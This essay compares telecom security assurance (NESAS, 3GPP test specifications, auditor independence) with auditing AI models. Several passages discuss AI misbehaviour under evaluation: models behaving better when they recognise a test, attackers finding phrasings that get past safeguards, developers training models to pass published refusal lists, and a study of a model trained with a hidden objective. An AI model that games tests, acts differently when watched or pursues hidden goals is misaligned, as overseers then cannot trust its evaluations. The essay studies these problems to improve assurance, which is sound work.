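The process audit relies on the inference that a vendor that works carefully will probably make secure equipment. Software offers good reasons to believe this. For example, a program that copies an incoming message into memory without checking its length may let an attacker overwrite other data. Engineers understand this flaw, and they can forbid the unsafe operation in a coding standard, spot it through review or with an automated tool, and confirm the repair by testing with an overlong message. Auditors who find that a vendor takes all these steps have grounds to expect fewer such flaws.

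Even so, they can only expect fewer flaws. The GSMA tells auditors that the continual improvement requirement aims to make flaws less likely, not eliminate them, and neither its methodology nor its guidance contains figures on how much audited vendors improve. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre combines vendors' own evidence with product tests, spot checks and third-party evidence, but still warns in its *Vendor Security Assessment* that such an approach "will always be fallible".

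A good development process is much weaker evidence of a trustworthy product for AI models than for telecom equipment. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of weights until its outputs score well on the training tasks. They choose the data and the scoring, but nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. No known training process guarantees that a model will behave as its developer intends, especially in situations unlike those in its training.

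Auditors of the model that summarises patient records for a hospital could review the training software and confirm that it used the approved data, that two engineers checked every change, and that nobody tampered with the result. They still could not conclude that the model will never leave out an allergy, because no line of the software determines whether it does. If the model does omit one, the developer may find no single cause to remove. The developer can train the model on more examples with allergies, but then has to test whether the new training fixed the omission and whether it made something else worse.

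A developer could therefore run every test in its framework, follow its advisers' recommendations and keep perfect records, and still release a model that behaves dangerously. An audit report that described the company as diligent would be accurate, but a buyer would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the model was safe.

### What auditors could still catch

Process audits are still useful for AI despite this limitation, because developers can also fail in ordinary ways. A team that is late for a launch may skip a test or run it on an earlier version of the model. An auditor who compares the test plan with the dated results would discover this, while testing only the released model might never reveal it.

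Auditors also know how to find weak security. The company's most valuable files are the model's weights, and METR counted 11 frameworks with provisions for protecting them. Many of the telecom requirements would transfer almost unchanged. An auditor could check that each employee has an individual account, that only those who need access have it, and that the company can trace every change to a person. The software reasoning still holds here because engineers know how thieves get into computer systems and which precautions make it harder.

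Auditors could also uncover decisions in which managers overrode safety advice, which testing the model would not reveal. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so an override would not in itself break the rules. But a board, regulator or large customer would want to know if overrides happened often, or always shortly before a launch.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation for similar reasons. They warn of "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about the whole from one part, such as a single model. In their view, risk arises from the combination of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so even a rigorous test of one model can miss it. They would also let auditors set their own measures and criteria, not only validate the ones a company has chosen.

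Process evidence is most valuable for information security, one of the four kinds of risk they want audits to cover. For deliberate misuse, an auditor can confirm that safeguards are running and that staff respond to reports of abuse, but only testing can show how easily a determined user gets around the safeguards. For social harms such as addiction to AI, an auditor can check whether the company looks for warning signs and acts on them. Process evidence is least valuable for unintended behaviour by the model itself, which includes the hospital's missing allergy.

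A buyer would therefore learn more from a failed audit than from a passed one. A developer that skipped its dangerous-capability tests has little evidence for its assurances about those capabilities, but if it ran them all, the buyer still has to ask how good the tests were.

### Audits of AI developers so far

Completed examinations of AI developers have mostly covered their models. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. The British and American governments' pre-release tests also examined models, and a developer can pass such a test without anyone checking whether it follows its own framework.

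Developers have meanwhile described their processes in more detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI writes that its approach draws on standards including ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, but a company can draw on a standard without an outside auditor confirming that it complies. This framework and the November account of reviews and halt orders correspond to the documents that a vendor hands over in the first round of NESAS, before the auditors pick any samples.

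## Standard tests and open-ended behaviour

Laboratories evaluate base stations under NESAS using the requirements and test cases in a Security Assurance Specification (SCAS). 3GPP can write these because its own standards already define what the equipment does. Nobody has written a comparable definition of what a general-purpose AI model does, and this causes most of the difficulty in testing AI models the same way.

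### How 3GPP writes a specification

3GPP starts by describing the product class, including a complete list of its features, and then works out what could go wrong. Its members list the assets worth protecting, such as administrators' passwords, state their assumptions about the equipment's surroundings, and decide how strong an attacker the equipment should withstand. For each threat, they choose whether to mitigate, accept or transfer it. According to the 2018 methodology that ETSI published, the analysis only has to be detailed enough for them to derive testable requirements from it in a reasonable time, and they do not aim for a complete list of threats.

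3GPP then checks the requirements against the security objectives. It adds a requirement where an objective has none, and removes any requirement that serves no objective. It also leaves out whatever other tests already cover. Conformance tests already check that a vendor's equipment exchanges the right messages with other companies' equipment, but they may not reveal whether it refuses what it should refuse. For example, a 4G network must not grant access to a phone with a 2G SIM card, but a network that wrongly let such phones in would still work normally for everyone else. A SCAS can add tests for prohibitions like this.

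Every requirement comes with a test case, which describes the starting state of the equipment, the steps the tester takes, the expected result and the evidence the tester must keep. ETSI says that "requirements are to be testable", so 3GPP has to redefine any requirement that can't be broken into test cases. A requirement that every account need a password, key or token is testable, because a tester can try to log in without one, but a requirement that a base station be secure would not be. To keep the evaluator's opinion out of the verdict, ETSI says that after a test "there cannot be any doubt whether the test passed or failed".

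3GPP acknowledged that the rule has limits. A test may cover only part of its requirement, since exhaustive testing can be impossible. For some requirements, the laboratory must read the vendor's documents and judge whether a design is adequate, and two readers may judge it differently.

Many kinds of equipment share features such as an operating system or a web server, so 3GPP keeps the common requirements in one document, TS 33.117. The European edition is ETSI's *Catalogue of general security assurance requirements* (2024), and 3GPP issued a further version in July 2025. 3GPP adds a requirement to the catalogue only after finding it useful for a particular product class. Because testing tools improve faster than the catalogue, laboratories may depart from its written steps. 3GPP asks them to prefer tools that other testers can obtain, to show that the new test covers at least as much as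 the written one, and to prove that they used the tool.

### Three tests from the catalogue

Equipment often leaves the factory with accounts such as "guest" already set up. Vendors must delete or disable these accounts, or block remote login if they can do neither. Even a disabled account needs a strong password, in case someone enables it by mistake. The catalogue exempts accounts that the equipment's own software needs, provided nobody can log in to them. The tester reads the vendor's list of predefined accounts, then logs in as an administrator and searches the account database for any that the vendor did not list. The tester then tries to log in remotely to the accounts that remain. A screenshot of a refused login can serve as evidence.

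This test would miss an account that a programmer had written directly into the software, because the account would not appear in the database. ETSI notes that tests for undocumented accounts of this kind "can be impossible to define in a general way", and the catalogue contains no such tests.

The port scan relies on a similar comparison between documents and equipment. A port is a numbered entry point at which a program waits for messages from the network. The vendor documents every open port, the service behind it and the purpose of that service. The tester checks that the equipment needs each service, runs a scanning program that tries every port, and compares the results with the vendor's list. If the vendor lists 12 open ports and the scanner finds 13, the tester can report a discrepancy without knowing what the thirteenth is for. It might belong to a maintenance program that an engineer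 installed during development and forgot to remove. Scanners cannot always tell whether a port is open, particularly with protocols that do not require a reply. The tester then needs another method, such as checking from inside the equipment.

Fuzzing searches for dangerous inputs that nobody has thought of. A tool sends malformed or unexpected messages over the protocols that outsiders can reach, and the tester checks whether the equipment handles them correctly and whether any service crashes. An attacker who knows how to cause a crash could disable the equipment.

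The instructions for fuzzing are less exact than those for the other two tests. ETSI asks for coverage "sufficient to be effective" and for "sufficient" repetitions, but gives no number for either. Effective tools are scarce for protocols used only in telecom, and a laboratory that cannot obtain one writes an explanation instead. Results can also vary between runs, so the tester and the vendor may have to agree on whether a failure was real. Two competent laboratories could therefore find different flaws in the same base station.

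But the tester can at least recognise a failure. Nobody can list every malformed message, yet a crashed service has failed whatever message caused it. 3GPP's standards also set limits on valid messages. In one common format, a message may contain at most 16 million bytes, with data nested no more than 32 levels deep, so a tester can send a message with 33 levels and expect an error.

### The attack test that 3GPP postponed

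3GPP planned to go beyond fixed tests with a step called Enhanced Vulnerability Analysis, described in its 2013 study. Skilled testers would attack the product much as a real adversary might. They would study its most important assets, work out possible routes of attack, and try them with more advanced tools than those used for port scans and fuzzing. For each flaw they found, they would judge whether anyone could exploit it where the equipment normally operates.

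3GPP also considered how to limit the search. It could define an attacker by criteria such as expertise and available time, and testers would use only the time and materials that such an attacker would have. Their confidential report would list the remaining flaws in order of severity. An operator might learn that an expert had spent two weeks trying to break into a base station and failed, which is easier to believe than a claim that nobody could ever break in.

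Basic questions were still open in 2013, including who would choose the tools and what counted as a route of attack. 3GPP decided to begin with the fixed tests so that everyone involved could gain experience, and to study the harder analysis later. ETSI's 2018 methodology left that analysis out of scope, as did 3GPP (2021), whose definition of the analysis still refers readers to a clause 7.2.5 that is not in its table of contents. The edition ETSI published in May 2024, for network products that run as software on shared computers, also left it out of scope, so 3GPP had still not added the analysis more than ten years after planning it.

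The wish to gain experience first does not fully explain such a long delay. Another likely reason is that the analysis conflicts with the rest of the method, because its verdict depends on who does the testing. One team might find a serious flaw in three days while another finds nothing in three weeks.

### Where an AI model departs from the pattern

For a general-purpose AI model, the open-ended work that 3GPP postponed makes up most of the task.

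A SCAS begins with a complete list of the product's features. For a base station, this list is long but finite, and it is much the same across manufacturers. Nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose model, because its developer may discover abilities that it never planned. Without a list, a standards body cannot check that its requirements cover everything that matters. A hospital can partly solve this problem by restricting its model to writing summaries, for which a standards body could write sensible requirements. But if a user can get the model to do something else, the laboratory will have tested only the intended use.

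Telecom testers can manage with a few test messages because programmers wrote rules that treat whole groups of messages alike. If one line of code rejects every message nested too deeply, a few tests of that line are informative about all such messages. No line of code plays this role inside an AI model, which may answer a question correctly and then fail when the user rewords it. The number of possible inputs is a weaker reason to think models are harder to test, because neither models nor telecom equipment can be tested on every input. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs that are just ten tokens long. Nobody can send a base station every possible message of 16 million bytes either.

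Whether an output does harm can also depend on who receives it and why. A laboratory protecting a base station and an attacker looking for a way in can use the same program to scan its ports. When a model is asked to write that program, the request may not reveal who will use it. 3GPP avoids this problem by testing the product alone and leaving operators to check the conditions at their own sites. AI evaluators who tested a model in isolation would miss harms that arise only in use.

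Finally, testers need to agree on the correct output. When someone tries to log in without a password, the system should refuse. But when a model condenses a patient's history into two pages, two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether to include a childhood operation. Testers can still agree about some model outputs. A calculation is right or wrong, and any doctor would agree that a summary must not omit a severe penicillin allergy. Requirements of that kind can be as strict as 3GPP's, but they cover only the errors that someone has thought to write down.

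Together, these differences make it risky to redefine a requirement until it is testable. Suppose a standards body wants models not to help people attack computer systems. It might redefine this as refusing each of 500 listed requests, which a laboratory could easily check. A developer could then train its model to refuse those requests but still help with similar ones that aren't on the list. Redefining telecom requirements leaves gaps too, as the accounts hidden in the software show. But deleting a default account removes a way into the equipment, whereas a model that refuses one request may comply with another that asks for the same thing.

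### What a thousand clean tests can prove

Testers who cannot cover every case can take a sample and estimate how often the model fails. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers pick n uses at random. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

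(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty samples of size n would contain no failures.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses of the model would lead to 30,000 failures.

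| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests do not rule out the higher figure. To lower that figure to one failure, testers would need 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of uses they are trying to make safe. They would also have to check the results. If a doctor needs ten minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 10,000 summaries would take almost 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

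Telecom laboratories often don't need this arithmetic. If equipment rejects one login to a disabled account, it should reject every later one for the same reason, unless someone changes the software or its settings.

The formula also depends on assumptions that AI testing often breaks. For example, test questions may not be independent. If testers write 20 versions of each of 50 questions, they have 1,000 tests, but the model may pass all 20 versions of a question for the same reason. In the worst case, the 1,000 tests are worth only 50, and the failure rate could be as high as 6%.

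Attackers break the assumption that the tests resemble real use, because they do not choose their inputs at random. If one in 10,000 ways of phrasing a forbidden request got past a model's safeguards, a thousand random tests would have about a 90% chance of missing the weakness. An attacker who used a program to try 30,000 phrasings would have about a 95% chance of finding it, and could then reuse the successful phrasing or post it online. Among attackers who used that phrasing, the failure rate might rise from one in 10,000 requests to nearly every request, without any change to the model.

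Ordinary use can also come to differ from the test sample. A hospital might test a model on typed letters from its own wards and later give it scanned letters from other hospitals. The earlier results would be a poor guide to how well it reads the scans. Even with the same letters, changing the instructions, tools or safeguards around the model could alter the results.

Testers also have to decide how many times to ask each question. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, it will get all of ten tries right only about 90% of the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep getting the same question right.

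### When a model recognises the test

A model's output can include remarks that it is being tested. If a new version attacked other computers less often than the old version in the same test, but made such remarks more often, the improvement would be hard to interpret, because the new version might behave better in general or mainly in situations that look like tests.

This threatens the validity of the test, meaning how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. If training has linked test-like situations with careful behaviour for any reason, the results will be too favourable, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. More tests of the same kind will not correct this, because they will all differ from real use in the same way. A base station would have this problem only if someone had programmed it to detect that it was in a laboratory.

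Evaluators can at least report how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without an attack but says in 600 of them that it is being tested. If the evaluators exclude those runs, 400 remain, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.75%. Even 0.75% could be too low, since a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

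They can also make tests more realistic or, where privacy rules allow, examine samples of real use. But a model with access to real systems can do real damage during a test, and replacing those systems with imitations may give it more clues that it is being tested.

### Properties that fit the telecom pattern

Much of what surrounds an AI model is ordinary software, which a laboratory could test almost as it tests a base station. For a hospital's record-summarising system, a specification might include these requirements:

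| Property | Requirement | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only named administrators can change the model's instructions | Try to change them from other accounts | An administrator may misuse the access |
| Logging | The system records every patient file that the model opens | Make it open a set of files and compare them with the log | Staff may never read the log |
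| Weight security | Only accounts on a short list can copy the model's weights | Try to copy them from other accounts and scan the servers for undocumented open ports | A thief may use an unknown flaw or a stolen password |
| Refusal on a fixed set | The model refuses each of 500 listed requests in ten tries | Send the requests and apply a written definition of refusal | The model may comply with requests outside the list |

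The refusal test is the weakest of these, because its result depends on the model's behaviour rather than on rules programmers wrote. Publishing the test would weaken it further. 3GPP can safely publish its test for default accounts, because a vendor that prepares for it by deleting those accounts has done what 3GPP wanted. But a developer that trains its model on 500 published requests may achieve little beyond passing the test. An AI laboratory would therefore need to keep some of its requests secret and replace them from time to time, which would make its results harder for outsiders to repeat.

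Ordinary software can also make some questions about the model's behaviour less important. The hospital cannot prove that its model will never try to email a patient's record to a stranger. But it can run the model on a server that cannot send email, and a laboratory can check this by trying to send messages from that server. This protection does not depend on how the model behaves. However, each restriction makes the model less useful. For example, a model without access to the appointment system cannot book appointments. Restrictions also do not prevent mistakes within the permitted task, such as leaving an allergy out of a summary.

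### Red-teaming and failure rates instead of a pass

One could reply that AI assurance does not need pass-or-fail tests for everything. Skilled testers can search for ways to make a model misbehave (red-teaming), and others can measure how often it fails. A buyer would then receive an estimate of the risk instead of a pass.

This reply is convincing for errors that are fairly common and easy to recognise. The hospital could pick 3,000 records at random from its own wards and ask doctors to check the model's summaries. If they found no missing allergies, the hospital could be 95% confident that the model omits them in no more than about 0.1% of similar records. A pass would not show whether the model was an improvement, but the hospital could compare this figure with the rate for summaries written by its own staff, which is probably not zero either.

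For attacks, red-teaming is more informative than random sampling because red-teamers, like attackers, look for the inputs most likely to succeed. The developer learns something definite when they find a weakness, but a result of no weaknesses depends on their skill, time and access to the model, and no formula like 3/n can turn it into a failure rate. 3GPP's postponed analysis would have faced the same difficulty, and its idea of a defined attacker would help here too. A report could state that four experts spent two weeks trying to obtain working attack code and failed. Buyers could compare reports that used the same conditions, although attackers with more time or better tools might still succeed.

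Neither method is adequate for rare catastrophes. To show at 95% confidence that a model helps someone cause mass harm in fewer than one in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion tests without such a case. People who want to cause mass harm would also behave differently from the average user in the sample. Better evidence may come from testing whether the model has the dangerous ability, as developers' safety frameworks already require for some risks, or from restricting what the model can access.

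Where measured rates are suitable, a scheme can still use them to reach a clear verdict. A regulator could require that a model omit serious allergies from no more than 0.1% of summaries, and that the sample be large enough to show this with 95% confidence. Someone would first have to decide which records to sample, which allergies count as serious and what rate is acceptable. In telecoms, vendors and operators settle comparable questions within 3GPP. Without an equivalent body for AI, two laboratories could make different choices, so the same model could pass at one and fail at the other.

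## Vendor self-testing and the independence of assessors

When two competent laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same product, it matters who chooses and pays the laboratory. 3GPP originally let vendors test their own equipment. The GSMA now requires outside laboratories, but the vendor still picks one, hires it and receives its report.

### Testing, declaring and certifying

Self-evaluation, in which the vendor tests its own product, is easy to confuse with self-declaration. In self-declaration, as ETSI (2018) defines it, the vendor presents its claims to the operator on the basis of an evaluation report that no certification authority has reviewed. A vendor could therefore make a self-declaration about a base station that an outside laboratory had tested. 3GPP's 2013 study dropped the word "self-certification" because it did not clearly distinguish the two steps.

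| Arrangement | Who tests the product | Outside check on the laboratory | Outside review of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation and self-declaration | Vendor | None | None |
| Accredited self-evaluation and self-declaration | Vendor's own laboratory | Accreditation body | None |
| Self-evaluation and third-party certification | Vendor | Depends on the scheme | Certification authority |
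| Third-party evaluation | Independent laboratory | Accreditation body | Only if the scheme adds certification |

In Annex C of the study, 3GPP compared giving a vendor's self-evaluation report directly to the operator with submitting it to a certification authority first. Giving it directly to the operator avoids certification costs and delays, but 3GPP warned that the assurance level "can be abused". Accrediting the vendor's laboratory would give operators more confidence. Certification would give them high confidence but take more time and money.

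The annex gives no prices or durations, and 3GPP wrote that it did not intend the analysis to rank the options. The "high confidence" it attributes to certification also seems generous. A certifier who reads a vendor's report can notice a missing test, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. But the vendor supplies that evidence, so the certifier would struggle to discover that the vendor had run its port scan on a specially prepared base station.

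When 3GPP compared methods, it decided not to require them to support self-evaluation. That requirement would have excluded Common Criteria, whose international recognition arrangement accepts only third-party evaluations.

### What accreditation examines

3GPP planned two checks on anyone who wanted to test equipment, including vendors. A national accreditation body would examine general laboratory practice under ISO/IEC 17025, and a specialised body would examine skills in mobile networks. The GSMA later took on the specialised role. 3GPP suggested that the specialised body might set an oral examination or a case study, or watch the laboratory run a pilot evaluation of a real product. A laboratory might then receive accreditation for only some types of equipment. 3GPP saw little point in such examinations unless they gave reproducible results.

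The GSMA adopted a simpler arrangement. Under its first laboratory rules, from October 2019, it accepted any laboratory that a recognised national body had accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 to perform 3GPP's tests. About 80 accreditation bodies had signed a mutual recognition arrangement by 2013, so laboratories in many countries could join without a separate GSMA examination.

However, a national body that accredits laboratories of every kind may know little about mobile networks, so in 2020 the GSMA added guidance for the telecom experts who help these bodies. It suggests that evaluators have at least two or three years' experience in security testing and that a highly experienced person lead each team. Evaluators must also know their tools well enough to interpret the results, since a badly configured scanner can report no problems in an insecure product.

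ISO/IEC 17025 also requires that laboratories not let commercial or financial pressure compromise their impartiality. They must keep looking for relationships that could bias them, including ownership, and show how they eliminate or minimise any risk they find. The southern African accreditation service uses a checklist, SADCAS's *Management Requirements of ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2024), in which a laboratory explains how it meets each requirement and cites its own policies or procedures. The assessor then records whether the laboratory conforms.

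The standard therefore allows a vendor to own a laboratory but treats that ownership as a risk to manage. For example, a vendor might have the head of its laboratory report to the board, so that a manager whose product launch depends on a pass has no authority over the testers. An assessor can check that this reporting line exists, but it is harder to check whether the testers still worry about their colleagues' deadlines.

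The GSMA's own rules add little about assessors' independence. They list three threats to a laboratory (incompetent staff, unsuitable procedures and unsuitable tools) and omit pressure from a vendor.

### Whether a vendor may own the laboratory

The GSMA has changed its position on whether vendors can own the laboratories that evaluate their products. The February 2021 version of FS.14, which contains the GSMA's rules for laboratories, defined a NESAS laboratory as one that "can be owned by any entity", and the sentence was still there in January 2022. Version 2.3, issued in September 2023, omits it and requires laboratories to be independent of the vendors whose products they evaluate. The GSMA calls this a clarification in the document's change history, but the earlier wording had allowed vendor ownership.

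Under that rule, a vendor can no longer use its own laboratory to test its own base station for NESAS. But the rule does not define independence. It sets no limit on how much of a laboratory a vendor may own, or on how much of the laboratory's income may come from one customer. Read literally, it would let one vendor's laboratory test a competitor's equipment, though few vendors would send their equipment to a competitor.

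An independent laboratory may also need the vendor's help. 3GPP's test catalogue for equipment that runs as software on shared computers allows a laboratory to use the vendor's test tools if it cannot obtain others, according to iTecSpec's *Catalogue of security requirements and related test cases for virtualized network product*. The vendor must control those tools under a quality management system. Laboratory staff may also work in the vendor's test facility if they lack the right environment. The GSMA's 2021 rules required the laboratory's own staff to run the tests wherever they took place.

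These exceptions are reasonable because few laboratories could afford to recreate a whole mobile network. But the exceptions can weaken a test even when the vendor is honest. If the vendor's engineers have misunderstood part of a protocol, they may have built the same mistake into both the base station and the tool that tests it.

The US Federal Communications Commission addressed a different kind of dependence in a rule on test laboratories that it adopted in May 2025. Companies need a laboratory's test results before they can sell many electronic devices in the United States. The rule bars the Commission from recognising laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies that certain companies or foreign adversary governments own, control or direct. In September 2025 the Commission began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government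 owned or controlled.

A laboratory could meet the GSMA's requirement but fail the Commission's if it is independent of the vendor but owned by a state that the United States distrusts. The Commission's rule is easier to apply than a general demand for impartiality, because ownership can be checked in records. But it excludes laboratories because of who controls them, even if they have never falsified a result, and it does nothing about a domestic laboratory that depends on one large customer.

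### Who authorises, chooses and pays

The scheme owner must publish lists of the auditing organisations and laboratories that it authorises. GSMA's 2025 framework lets the scheme owner base authorisation on accreditation, assignment or "other suitable means". Another scheme owner could therefore choose its assessors without requiring ISO/IEC 17025, as long as they meet the NESAS requirements.

According to its page on appointed auditors, the GSMA selected two companies by tender, atsec and NCC Group, and lets the vendor choose between them. In its 2020 overview, the GSMA said it appointed and contracted the auditors itself. This gives auditors some protection, because a dissatisfied vendor cannot remove them from the list. However, the vendor can choose the other company next time, so an auditor known for strictness could lose work.

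Laboratories have less protection from commercial pressure because the vendor selects an authorised laboratory and contracts directly with it, unless the scheme owner adds constraints. A vendor may need many products and releases evaluated, so a laboratory that fails one base station risks losing future work worth far more than the fee for that test.

The two auditing companies also offer related services. atsec's *Telecommunication Industry* page advertises NESAS audits, product tests, training and assessments of how ready a product is for the scheme. A company that helped a vendor prepare might be reluctant to conclude in a later audit that the preparation had failed. The page does not indicate whether atsec ever provides both readiness assessments and audits to the same vendor. NCC Group became an authorised test laboratory in December 2022, after its appointment as an auditor (NCC Group,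 2022). If one company did both the audit and the testing for a vendor, its laboratory would be judging evidence that its own auditors had asked for. The laboratory's staff would understand the audit well, but they might be less likely to notice what the auditors had missed.

The vendor can also influence the audit report, because both the vendor and the auditors must sign it. This lets the vendor correct factual mistakes and makes it hard for the vendor to dispute the findings afterwards. But the vendor can also withhold its signature to bargain over wording. For example, it could hold out for "minor" when an auditor wants to call slow security fixes a "major" problem. One remedy would be to let auditors issue a report without the vendor's agreement and attach the vendor's objections, so that readers could judge the dispute.

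The laboratory's report goes to the vendor, and the scheme owner does not have to name any other recipients. A vendor could therefore try several laboratories and show operators only the best result. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of passing a borderline product. A vendor that tried three laboratories would have an 87.5% chance of at least one pass. If laboratories had to send every report to the scheme owner, the vendor could no longer hide failed attempts.

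### Criticism of the vendors' control

Commsrisk's *Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia Pass GSMA Security Audit* raised some of these concerns after the first audits in 2020. It pointed out that the GSMA had given few details about the audits, that Huawei was a major sponsor of the GSMA, and that the GSMA had cut a fifth of its staff after cancelling Mobile World Congress, its main source of revenue. Commsrisk suggested that trade bodies would be keen for every vendor to pass while the US government was trying to drive Huawei out of allied networks.

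These facts show that the GSMA had reasons to welcome a favourable result, but they are not evidence that the auditors were lenient. The four vendors may have met the requirements, especially as they could correct failings during the audit. The GSMA calls the scheme "unbiased" and "industry-funded". Both descriptions could be accurate, but an outsider who cannot read the reports has little way to check whether the scheme is unbiased.

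Commsrisk also objected that vendors could decide whether customers saw the results of product evaluations. It contrasted this with the published reports of the UK's Huawei evaluation centre, which in 2019 offered "only limited assurance" about the company's equipment.

The GSMA replies that confidentiality makes thorough audits possible. A vendor can let auditors examine material that it would never give to customers, many of whom also buy from its competitors. A detailed report could also help attackers if it described a flaw that operators had not yet fixed.

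These are good reasons to withhold some details, but weaker reasons to let the vendor decide whether anyone learns that an evaluation took place and what the result was. The UK reports show that an evaluator can publish critical conclusions without publishing the source code it evaluated.

A voluntary scheme also has to persuade vendors to join. *Standards Driven Security Assurance for Mobile Networks* (Lachmund and Moran, 2016) describes market acceptance and participation as design constraints, alongside cost and security. If the GSMA had published every failure from the start, some vendors might have stayed away, and operators would have learned nothing about them. This argument weakens once large operators or governments demand NESAS reports, because vendors then have a strong reason to take part even on stricter terms.

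### A trial of who pays the auditor

None of this shows whether vendors' control changes what assessors report. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly reports from private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

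The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in the new system and left the others in the old one. In the new system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff later repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings.

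Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that let their clients pass. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

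Some auditors worked in both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The difference therefore came at least partly from the auditors' incentives, not only from the new system attracting more honest people.

Re-checks work as a deterrent if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from a false report. Let G be what an assessor gains by falsely passing a client, q the probability that a re-check exposes this, and L the loss if it does. Dishonesty does not pay when

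q × L > G

If the chance of a re-check, q, is 20%, the loss from exposure must be more than five times the gain from falsifying a result to deter a laboratory. A laboratory that expected $500,000 in future profit from keeping a vendor happy would have to stand to lose more than $2.5 million, perhaps by losing its authorisation. The chance of exposure rises with the number of falsified results. If a laboratory falsifies five results and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of exposing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

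### How far the result applies elsewhere

The trial is strong evidence that being a third party is not enough to make an assessor honest, since the auditors in both systems were legally separate from the plants. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the trial does not show which reform mattered most. A scheme that adopted only central payment could not count on the same improvement.

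The trial also does not show that NESAS reports are false. Telecom laboratories go through accreditation, and the large security companies among them have other customers who could leave after a scandal. Operators can also repeat some tests on the equipment they buy, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could invent a pollution reading that its client's customers would never check.

Re-checks are most useful when a second assessor can measure the same thing. If a laboratory reports that a base station has 12 open ports, another laboratory can scan the same release in the same configuration. A judgement that code reviews were "appropriate" is harder to re-check, because a different answer might reflect an honest disagreement. A judgement that an AI safety case is convincing is harder to re-check for the same reason.

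In some respects the danger may be greater for AI than it was in Gujarat. Plants there could choose among many auditors, whereas only a few organisations can test the most capable AI models. These organisations depend on a handful of developers for access, so losing one could mean losing a large part of their work.

### Tests that AI developers run on themselves

AI developers commonly publish the results of their own safety tests when they release a model. In 3GPP's terms, this is self-evaluation followed by self-declaration, usually without accreditation. A hospital reading such a report does not know which tests the developer left out, or whether the developer tried several test setups and reported the most favourable one.

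Self-testing is still useful. The developer can test early versions before anyone outside sees them, run far more tests than most outsiders could afford, and study the model's internals and training data. A ban on self-testing would remove much of the available evidence.

Accrediting a developer's internal testing team could help, but ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation covers particular tests. A laboratory can get it for NESAS because 3GPP has written those tests down. An accreditation body could confirm that an AI developer's team keeps good records and calibrates its tools, but it would have no agreed procedure to judge the team's search for dangerous behaviour against.

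3GPP's idea of a pilot evaluation would help here. An accreditation body could give evaluators a model with several planted weaknesses and see how many they find. A team that found eight out of ten would have shown some skill, at least with weaknesses of that kind. The body would need a new model for each examination, because a team that already knew the planted weaknesses could pass without being able to find others.

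Annex C's combination of self-evaluation and outside certification may suit AI better than it suited telecoms. A developer could run a million tests and give a certifier the full logs, the test setup and an identifier for the model. The certifier could then check the records for gaps and repeat a random 1% of the tests, which would cost much less than repeating them all. If the developer had falsified 500 results, the chance of a random sample of 10,000 missing all of them would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. To recognise a false result, the certifier would have to allow for ordinary variation in the model's answers. The certifier would also need authority to add some tests of its own, because repeating a sample can't show whether the developer chose easy tests.

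### Access, time and the right to publish

Outside evaluators' access limits what they can find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, failed. Four teams and one deliberately altered model are too few to show how often limited access would hide a problem, but the result supports requiring deeper access at the higher AI Assurance Levels.

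To have a product tested under the GSMA's 2021 NESAS rules, a vendor had to give the laboratory the product, its documentation, the audit report and details of the configuration. An AI scheme could similarly require developers to provide the exact version planned for release, a version without safety filters, and records of their own tests. Without the unfiltered version, an evaluator could not tell whether the model lacked a dangerous ability or the filters blocked attempts to use it.

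Assessors also need enough time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made testing more efficient. Automation saves time when the questions already exist, but it helps less when evaluators must first learn how a new model behaves to know what to look for.

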